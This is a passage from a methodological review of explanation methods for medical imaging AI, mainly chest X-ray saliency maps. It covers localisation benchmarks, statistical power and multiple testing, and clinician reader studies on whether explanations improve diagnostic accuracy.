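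WeNLEX is designed to write explanations that reflect how the classifier processes an X-ray. It writes a sentence for each predicted diagnosis, and another network turns that sentence into an artificial X-ray, which the classifier then processes. Training penalises WeNLEX if the classifier's internal features differ from those for the real X-ray, or if the classifier no longer predicts the same diagnosis. A separate penalty keeps the sentences close in style to a small database of clinicians' explanations, with as few as five per diagnosis.

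WeNLEX needs far fewer written examples, but it does not remove the reporting habits. Rio-Torto and colleagues also produced a version for patients by switching to a database of simplified explanations, so the database shapes the wording. If two of the five examples for a diagnosis contain "again," the system may learn to write it about patients with no earlier scan. With so few examples, the choice of examples is another source of variation, which a team could test by training WeNLEX with several different sets.

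### Whether different networks should have the same explanation

Two networks trained with different seeds are different models, so faithful explanations of them should sometimes differ too. *Responsibility* (2022), which explains a model by finding the training examples that influenced it most, takes this view. It trained a model with three seeds, found different influential examples each time, and counted this as a success for the method. Arun and colleagues also concede that two models need not have the same explanation, although they consider some consistency desirable. By contrast, Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, proposes a measure based on stability for finding the models with the best explanations.

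The objection is right about a single installed network. A hospital that wants to know why its classifier flagged a patient needs an explanation of that classifier, regardless of what another training run would have produced. But Watson and colleagues argue that users do not expect explanations to change after a routine update, so a hospital should check the explanations again whenever it retrains the classifier.

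The objection does not justify a general claim based on one network. If a paper concludes from one network's maps that the shape of the heart is enough to detect cardiomegaly, but half of the retrained networks highlight the lungs, the paper has described only one training run. With a few thousand cases, a team can usually train ten or twenty networks and report how many produce maps that support the conclusion.

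Researchers can also check whether a difference between maps reflects a difference between the networks. Suppose one network's map highlights the chest tube and another's highlights the collapsed lung. If digitally removing the tube lowers only the first network's score, the networks rely on different features, as the maps suggest. If both scores fall by the same amount, at least one of the maps is misleading. The test is also useful when all the maps agree, because every retrained network may have learned the same shortcut.

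## Comparing saliency maps with areas marked by radiologists

A saliency map could highlight the wrong part of the X-ray even if every retrained network produced the same map. To check this, researchers ask radiologists to mark each finding on the image, then measure how well the map matches the marks. Reports do not include these marks, so a team with an image-report dataset has to pay for them separately.

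### Hit rate and overlap

The hit rate uses only the pixel with the highest saliency. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which tests a self-explainable chest X-ray classifier, counts a hit if this pixel lies inside the area a radiologist marked. If it does for 30 of 50 findings, the hit rate is 0.60.

Overlap scores use the whole highlighted region. Researchers choose a cutoff, keep the pixels above it and calculate the intersection over union (IoU):

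IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

If a radiologist marks 1,000 pixels and the map highlights 3,000, including all the marked ones, the IoU is 1,000/3,000, or 0.33. If the map instead highlights 1,000 pixels, of which only 500 are marked, the IoU is 500/1,500, also 0.33. The same score can therefore mean that the highlighted region is too large or that it is partly in the wrong place.

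The cutoff can change the result even when the network stays the same. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew boxes around the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and compared them with 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on ChestX-ray14 images. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 65% of the map's range shrank the typical box from 2.8 to 1.4 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 12% to 5%, while the share with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 57% to 58%.

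### Matching the radiologist is not the same as explaining the model

If a saliency map overlaps little with the area a radiologist marked, the classifier may be using the wrong evidence, the saliency method may be misrepresenting the classifier, or both. For example, if a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest tubes, a faithful map highlights the tube. The radiologist marks the air around the lung, so the map scores poorly even though it correctly shows what the classifier uses. A misleading map could highlight the air and score well, which would hide the classifier's reliance on tubes.

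To test faithfulness, Qiu divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covered one cell at a time with the image's average brightness and recorded how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and the saliency map is 1 if the cells have the same order in both and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The experiment compared Grad-CAM with its predecessor, class activation mapping, and with Qiu's own method, PACE. PACE multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same place in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map does not use the classifier. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121.

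| Method | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the effect of covering each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 53% | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 57% | 0.20 |
| PACE | 64% | 0.15 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. PACE was also the least faithful on the other two network designs, and Qiu recommends it for locating a finding but not for explaining a prediction. All three correlations are low, but the test is imperfect because an X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data.

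### The 2022 benchmark

The standard benchmark for chest X-rays is CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the CheXpert test set, which has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two gives the human score, which *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) treats as an upper limit set by variation between readers.

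Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally performed best, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and its IoU was 24% lower. Its hit rate was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings and not significantly different for the other three. Its IoU was significantly lower for five findings and significantly higher for two, atelectasis and consolidation. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edges of a finding, and even their best average IoU, for an enlarged heart, was only 0.72.

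The saliency maps could localise a finding poorly even when the model classified it well. For medical devices, the AUC was 0.97 but the hit rate was 0.36. The maps did worst on findings that were small, long or irregular.

The number of cases varied greatly between findings. An analysis of how localisation related to the network's confidence used 2,365 cases across all ten findings, but only 11 for pneumothorax and 50 for lung lesions. Grad-CAM's hit rate for lung lesions was 66% lower than the radiologists', with a 95% interval of 35% to 92%. The benchmark is strong evidence that Grad-CAM locates findings less well than radiologists overall, but the size of the gap for a rare finding is much less certain.

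Two features of the design affect the comparison. The radiologists knew which findings were present, so they only had to locate them. The maps were averaged over many versions of the network, and maps from a single version had a lower hit rate for six of the ten findings. A team using maps to explain a single network should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

### How much of the score comes from position

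The heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a map can match the marks for an enlarged heart without responding to the image. Qiu measured this effect by comparing each box from a saliency map with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or fixed at the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box always met the loosest standard. Islam and colleagues' maps, which highlighted the heart in patients with cardiomegaly, are therefore weak evidence that their network had learned to recognise an enlarged heart.

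ChestX-ray14 had boxes for seven other findings. With DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM significantly beat the best repositioned box for three or four of them, depending on how Qiu measured overlap. Class activation mapping did so for two. On CheXlocalize, both methods succeeded for only two or three findings out of eight to ten.

Radiologists did better on the same test, beating the repositioned boxes for four to seven of the seven or eight findings. Much of that variation came from which group of radiologists supplied the reference. The three benchmark readers drew smaller areas, typically 68% of the size of those drawn by the other two. Using the smaller areas as the reference instead of the larger ones reduced the radiologists' result from seven of eight findings to four.

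### Two networks at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether doctors can use saliency maps to spot when an individual prediction is wrong. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on 76,491 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and used another 13,795 for validation. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. They tested both networks on 21,834 other ChestX-ray14 images from NIH, 720 CheXpert images from Stanford and 3,000 images from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site.

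The tests covered up to 12 findings per X-ray, for a total of 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network. Software extracted the NIH labels from reports, while groups of three or five radiologists agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels.

Both networks still ranked images well at the new sites. For the eight findings labelled at both NIH and Stanford, DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82. For the ten findings that could be tested in Hanoi, its average rose from 0.83 to 0.89, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner.

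The thresholds chosen on NIH data transferred badly to Stanford, so the networks made different mistakes at each site. DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the pulmonary edema cases at NIH but only 1 of 121 at Stanford, and ViT-B/16 detected none. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. Sensitivity rose for other findings. For example, ViT-B/16's sensitivity for atelectasis went from 50% to 70%.

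The next table gives the Grad-CAM hit rates. The first row covers the 520 Stanford findings that the CheXlocalize radiologists had also located.

| Marked findings | Number | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, also located by radiologists | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| NIH, all | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Hanoi, all | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

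The gap between the networks and the radiologists is too large to be chance, since the 95% interval is 0.529 to 0.619 for DenseNet-121 and 0.862 to 0.915 for radiologists. The network had missed some of the marked findings, which may have lowered its hit rate. For findings that DenseNet-121 flagged at Stanford, the hit rate was 0.687.

The averages also hide large differences between findings. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for an enlarged heart at NIH and 0.053 for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. A site's average therefore depends heavily on which findings its radiologists marked.

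### Whether a plausible map means a correct flag

Hit rate cannot identify false alarms, because a radiologist has nothing to mark when the finding is absent. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Software outlined the region containing the lungs and heart, and they calculated an enrichment score:

Enrichment = share of the map's total saliency inside the region / share of the image that the region covers

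If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the saliency, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

They then compared correct flags with wrong ones, and the next table gives the AUCs. An enrichment AUC of 0.5 means that, given a correct flag and a wrong one, either was equally likely to have the more concentrated map. The confidence column is based on how far the network's output exceeded its threshold.

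| Site | DenseNet-121 flags | Wrong flags | Enrichment, DenseNet-121 | Confidence, DenseNet-121 | Enrichment, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 9,296 | 5,908 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 480 | 226 | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 1,160 | 656 | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

A team with only the NIH data would conclude that a saliency map's concentration on the chest does not help predict whether DenseNet-121 is right, while a team with only the Hanoi data would conclude that it does. Both teams would have plenty of cases, and the 95% intervals (0.468 to 0.502 for NIH, 0.586 to 0.649 for Hanoi) do not overlap. More X-rays from its own site would only make each team more confident in its conclusion.

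The training set was also large, so a shortage of training cases cannot explain the disagreement. Grad-CAM was not the cause either. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per site, LIME scored 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, while SHAP scored 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi.

### How pooling findings produced the difference

Much of the difference disappeared when Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately. For DenseNet-121, the median score for a single finding was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The pooled scores differed much more because they also included comparisons between flags for different findings.

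In a simplified example, a network flags 100 enlarged hearts and 100 infiltrations (hazy patches in the lung) at each of two hospitals. The maps for enlarged hearts always have higher enrichment, but within each finding, enrichment doesn't distinguish correct flags from wrong ones. At the first hospital, half the flags for each finding are correct, so the pooled AUC is 0.50. At the second, 62 of the heart flags and 38 of the infiltration flags are correct. Most correct flags there are for enlarged hearts, and most wrong ones are for infiltrations, so the formula used earlier for pooled hospitals, (1 + P − N)/2, gives an AUC of (1 + 0.62 − 0.38)/2, or 0.62.

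The real data fit this pattern. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.33 for infiltrations. The network flagged 195 infiltrations there, but only 58 X-rays showed one, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. Enlarged hearts made up 15% of all flags in Hanoi and 3% at NIH. A hospital's mix of patients can therefore make saliency maps look informative even if they do not help a doctor judge any particular finding.

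Chapagai and colleagues are less certain about the rest of the difference. Some flags counted as wrong at NIH were probably real findings that the reports had left out. Also, all the Hanoi images were taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back.

The team built an error detector from the network's confidence and how much its output changed when the X-ray was mirrored, then fitted it on half the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. Because of the reversal, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUC for DenseNet-121 flags in Hanoi from 0.669 to 0.646. At NIH, where the detector was fitted, more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany errors. Across both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals ruled out any AUC gain above 0.011.

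Confidence alone was more useful than enrichment. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%. For missed findings, refitting the detector on local cases made enrichment somewhat useful, raising the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 at Stanford for both networks and in Hanoi for DenseNet-121. The refitted detectors put much more weight on enrichment than the NIH version had, so this information did not transfer either.

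The study tested only one way of summarising a saliency map, enrichment, which is the same whether the saliency falls on the diseased lung or the healthy one. A more precise measure might do better. The team also trained only one network of each design, so some of the results could change after retraining.

### Comparing two methods on 50 images

Claims that one saliency method is better than another often rest on a small set of marked images. Suppose method A hits the marked area on 30 of 50 images (0.60) and method B on 25 (0.50), with A alone hitting on 10 images and B alone on 5. As in a comparison of two classifiers, only the 15 images where the methods disagree help show which is better.

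McNemar's exact test treats the 15 disagreements like coin tosses. If the methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any disagreement. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1)/2¹⁵ = 0.30

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways A could win each total from 10 to 15 of the disagreements. A result at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time by chance, so it is very weak evidence for A. No gap of five hits could reach the usual 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p, when the methods disagree on only five images and A wins them all, is 2/2⁵, or about 0.06.

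A non-significant result does not show that the methods are equally good either. The approximate 95% interval for the difference in hit rate runs from −0.05 to 0.25. The number of images needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference is:

n = [1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)]²/d²

Here d is the difference in hit rate between the two methods, and q is the share of images on which only one method scores a hit. With d = 0.10 and q = 0.30, about 230 images are needed. With 50 images, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four.

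Few public collections have 230 marked images of a single finding. ChestX-ray14 has between 79 and 180 boxes per finding. Of the Stanford images that Chapagai and colleagues used, 233 showed atelectasis, 16 showed a pneumothorax and 10 showed a lung lesion. The Indiana collection has 332 frontal images of enlarged hearts, so radiologists could mark 230 of them, but it has only 45 of pulmonary edema.

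Pooling findings increases the number of cases, but they are no longer independent when one X-ray shows several findings. In Qiu's version of CheXlocalize, 2,744 boxes come from 584 images, so Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole images rather than boxes.

### Testing many methods and findings

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Comparing every pair among seven saliency methods takes 21 tests. If the methods were all equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. The real chance is lower because the tests share methods and images. Repeating the comparison for ten findings takes 210 tests, about ten of which could be significant by chance.

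The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.10 would then take about 450 images with 21 tests, and about 610 images of each finding with 210 tests.

Holm's method is less strict. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Qiu used it to compare Grad-CAM with the repositioned boxes on seven findings. For lung nodules, with three networks trained from different seeds, only one of the two boxes was close enough to the radiologist's on 10, 8 and 7 images, and it was always Grad-CAM's. The p-values were 0.002, 0.008 and 0.016. Nodules ranked fourth by p-value among the seven findings, so Holm's method multiplied these values by four, which raised the last to 0.06. Qiu required significance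 with all three seeds, so did not count nodules as a success for Grad-CAM.

These corrections cover only the tests that researchers report, but trying several cutoffs or ways of drawing a box also gives a method more chances to outperform another. PACE scored 64% to Grad-CAM's 57% when Qiu drew the box around the largest highlighted region, but 42% to Grad-CAM's 56% when the box surrounded the region containing the map's peak. Qiu had also chosen PACE's settings using the same 984 boxes, because ChestX-ray14 has no separate marked images for validation.

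A team with few marked images can reduce the problem by choosing one main comparison before looking at the results. Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses in advance and labelled their later analyses, including the analysis of each finding, as exploratory.

### Current practice with small datasets

Many studies have no marked images. In *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, Shahi and Bagale (2025) trained seven networks on 5,856 images without radiologists' marks. They kept the strongest 20% of each Grad-CAM map and measured what share of it fell inside a rough lung outline that was the same for every patient. They did this on a "representative subset" of the test images but do not give its size.

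Shahi and Bagale's results do not support their conclusion that the networks relied mainly on clinically meaningful lung regions. They report an average for each of seven networks on bacterial and viral pneumonia, and in 11 of these 14 averages, less than half of the retained saliency fell inside the outline. For five of the networks, the share was higher on normal X-rays than on either type of pneumonia. MobileNet-V3 had the highest share for both types, but without the number of images, readers cannot tell how much of its lead is due to chance.

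In *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model X-rays and reports from the Indiana data, along with basic image statistics and a numerical summary of a Grad-CAM saliency map. They claim that requiring these sources to agree makes the model's answers more accurate and trustworthy.

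Simple classifiers trained on features from 1,000 examinations reached an AUC of 0.918 with the report text alone and 0.925 with image statistics and Grad-CAM summaries added. With a second text encoder, the AUC rose from 0.925 to 0.930. Both gains are small and have no confidence intervals. The Grad-CAM summaries alone gave an AUC of 0.519, and adding only them to the text left the AUC at 0.918. The paper acknowledges that the extra signals provide limited benefit on their own.

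It also reports that unsupported medical terms fell from 1.14 to 0.25 per examination when the model received the report. Adding the image statistics and Grad-CAM summaries to the report raised the figure slightly, to 0.28, but using them without the report reduced it from 1.14 to 0.60.

Khan and colleagues studied the model's written reasoning on 50 examinations. With the extra inputs, the average length of the evidence it cited fell from 19.4 to 15.3 words, which they interpret as more concise reasoning. The standard deviations were 14 and 18 words, so the change could easily be chance unless the lengths with and without the extra inputs were strongly correlated across examinations. Khan and colleagues also describe the model's uncertainty as calibrated. Calibration would require higher uncertainty on the cases the model gets wrong, but without the extra inputs it gave the same value, 0.70,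 for every examination.

One change in the 50 examinations is large enough to be convincing. All the original answers included a safety note, but only 40 of the 50 (80%) did with the extra inputs (exact McNemar p = 0.002). The paper nevertheless concludes that the method consistently produces safety-aware responses.

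## Experiments with clinicians: whether explanations help

A saliency map may not help doctors make better decisions, even if it stays similar when the model is retrained and matches radiologists' marks. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians (the readers) diagnose a set of cases with different kinds of AI help.

### What the experiments measure

The main outcome is usually diagnostic accuracy. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare readers who see both the AI's output and an explanation with readers who see only the output. Comparing the first group with readers who get no AI help measures the combined effect of the AI and the explanation.

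Clinicians often follow wrong advice, so reliance is a separate outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians adopted the AI's advice 64% of the time when they were wrong on their own and the AI was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they resisted its advice 65% of the time.

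Average accuracy can hide a change in how much doctors rely on an AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases, and an explanation raises doctors' accuracy from 90% to 94% when the AI is right but lowers it from 40% to 28% when the AI is wrong. The doctors' overall accuracy rises from 80% to 80.8%. At another hospital, where the AI is right on 60% of cases, the same effects would lower doctors' overall accuracy from 70% to 67.6%.

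Researchers also measure how long readers take and how much they say they trust the AI. Both are hard to interpret alone. A faster reader may have understood the advice sooner or checked it less carefully, and more trust is an improvement only when the advice is right.

Clinicians' preference for an explanation also does not show that it leads to better decisions. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave their highest ratings to a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. Across all the formats tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

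### Clinicians and cases are both samples

An explanation may help some clinicians more than others, and it may help more with some cases than with others. If every reader diagnoses every case both with and without the explanation, the variance of the average benefit is:

Variance = reader variance/R + case variance/C + interaction variance/(R × C)

R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. Reader variance measures how much the true benefit differs between clinicians, and averaging over R clinicians divides it by R. Case variance measures how much the benefit differs between cases, and is likewise divided by C. The interaction term covers the remaining variation, such as when a heatmap happens to help one doctor with one patient, and it shrinks as the total number of readings grows.

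Suppose the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With five readers, the first term is 36/5, or 7.2, so the standard error is at least 2.7 points however many cases they read. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 7 points either side of the average. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five readers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the average benefit were 5 points, the interval would be about −2 to 12.

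The next table adds standard deviations of 10 points between cases and 40 points for the interaction. The interaction would have a standard deviation of about 40 points if the explanation changed whether one diagnosis in six was correct.

| Readers | Cases | Total readings | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
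| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.5 |

Increasing the number of cases tenfold barely helps a study with only five readers, and a hundred readers cannot make up for having only ten cases. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating reader studies, gives an example in which doubling the cases halves the error variance but leaves the reader variance unchanged. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes software that treats both readers and cases as random, so that the conclusions apply to clinicians and patients outside the study.

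*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI support but no explanations, and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The reported effect size implies that the gain had a standard deviation of about 10 points across dermatologists, though some of this variation reflects the limited number of cases each one read. The 95% interval for the average gain is about 0.6 to 5.0 points. With only five such dermatologists, the standard error would have been 4.3 points, larger than the average gain of 2.8 points.

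Some studies have hundreds of cases but very few readers. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They always read the images without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images twice. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order or by using separate groups of readers. Separate groups require more people, because readers are no longer compared with themselves and differences in their skill affect the result.

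### The 2026 systematic review

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, found by searching five databases up to November 2025. The median study had 10 evaluators, and 33 of the 51 had 10 or fewer. The review's total of 861 clinicians includes the 118 participants in the largest study, who were not medical experts.

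The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

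The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions overstate the evidence for explanations. One comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. The AI alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the 0.8 points added by the maps were not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review that also covers work outside imaging, is less favourable. Of its 13 studies of explanations and performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm.

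Explanations have the weakest record on safety, meaning whether they stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. In one of the six studies, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In a study outside the safety group, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients with possible COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses.

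Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI but rarely their accuracy. They see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases, or on clinical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks. The evidence for this is limited. The strongest study of example-based explanations is the one with 118 non-experts, and the two that reported safety benefits had 10 and 16 clinicians. For prostate MRI, radiologists rated heatmaps poorly in one study and concept-based explanations well in another, but the studies had 10 and 7 radiologists and different designs.

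The review rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk, which adds up to 52 instead of 51. It did not combine the results statistically because the studies differed too much. Its table therefore gives a study with three readers the same weight as one with 35.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

The review does not include a much larger experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that the team randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

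Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that baseline with each kind of help, in percentage points.

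| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps exposed the bias. For the age-based model, they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Clinicians could have noticed this and ignored the prediction, but most of the loss in accuracy remained with the heatmaps. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss as evidence that the stakes of explanation are high. However, the loss was larger without the heatmaps, so it does not show that they caused the harm.

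Healthcare Dive reports that adding heatmaps to the biased model produced an improvement of 2.3 points, which was not significant. The 95% interval must therefore extend at least 2.3 points either side, so a true improvement of 4.6 points or more remains possible. The experiment is strong evidence that clinicians do not reliably catch a biased model by looking at its heatmaps, but it does not prove that heatmaps are useless for this. It also used only nine written cases, and the answers had no consequences for patients.

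### Boxes compared with example images

Another large experiment, published in 2024, compared two types of explanation for chest X-rays. A US team recruited 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight cases from MIMIC-CXR with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six cases and wrong on two, chosen at random. The team randomly assigned each physician to see either boxes around the important parts of the X-ray or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists prepared both types of explanation by hand.

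| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example image | Difference, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) | 7.5 | 4 to 11 |
| Incorrect | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) | −2.5 | −11 to 6 |

These intervals treat every diagnosis as independent. The published standard errors are smaller, about 1 point for incorrect advice, but they match a calculation that uses the experiment's total of 1,735 diagnoses as the size of every group. The correct group sizes give standard errors of about 3 points. The data therefore cannot show whether boxes make physicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice.

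The choice of cases adds uncertainty. When the advice was correct, the advantage of boxes ranged from 18 points for a rib fracture to −2 points for pneumonia. If the eight cases are a random sample of those that physicians see, the 95% interval for the average advantage is about 1 to 13 points, nearly twice as wide as the one in the table. Radiologists benefited significantly from boxes only when the AI's stated confidence was low, and the other physicians only when it was high. This suggests that the benefit depends on both the physician and the stated confidence, but eight cases are weak evidence for such a detailed pattern.

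Physicians spent about 19 seconds considering the AI's advice when it came with boxes and 23 when it came with example images. They also aligned with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Their ratings of the AI's usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect on their decisions.

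The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it does not show whether either type of explanation was better than none. Its results are evidence against a general preference for example-based explanations, at least when the example is a single typical image.

### Whether newer experiments agree

In several newer experiments, more explanation was not always better. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested increasing levels of explanation on 28 US clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. Ud Din and colleagues report that more detailed explanations were harder to understand, lowered diagnostic accuracy and had no significant effect on trust.

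In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of 116 clinicians over AI alone (p = 0.34). A later melanoma study found a gain of 2.8 points among 76 dermatologists. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier study may have missed a small benefit.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a larger benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 CT and MRI cases. One group had no AI help. The other three received diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4, which has since been superseded. One of these groups saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw it with a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third saw it with step-by-step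 reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

Better advice may explain some of that second difference. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 75% when it did not, a difference of one case in 20. In another analysis, Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help differed most, so it does not rule out a benefit. But the list now scored higher than the reasoning, so it is hard to say which explanation format is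 better.

Written support can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the experiment with 46 physicians, those who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77% when it had one. Those who were initially right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, similarly found that when the AI's advice was wrong, a factually correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it.

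### What small studies can and cannot do

Small studies are good at finding common problems with how an explanation works in practice. If a display would confuse 30% of clinicians, a study of eight has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects 5% of clinicians, the chance is only 34%.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used an AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. They found one type of explanation helpful for checking individual lesions but too shallow to justify the overall stage. Another type gave more depth but took more mental effort. A developer can use such comments to redesign the display before paying for a trial. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which eight clinicians saw AI results for ten patients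 and an expert group then discussed the findings.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which two radiologists read ten CT cases and rated how useful the AI was and how much it influenced their judgement. The ratings may help the developers improve the system, but they are very weak evidence of how other radiologists would respond. Studies like this cannot establish how much an explanation improves accuracy, or show that it is safe.

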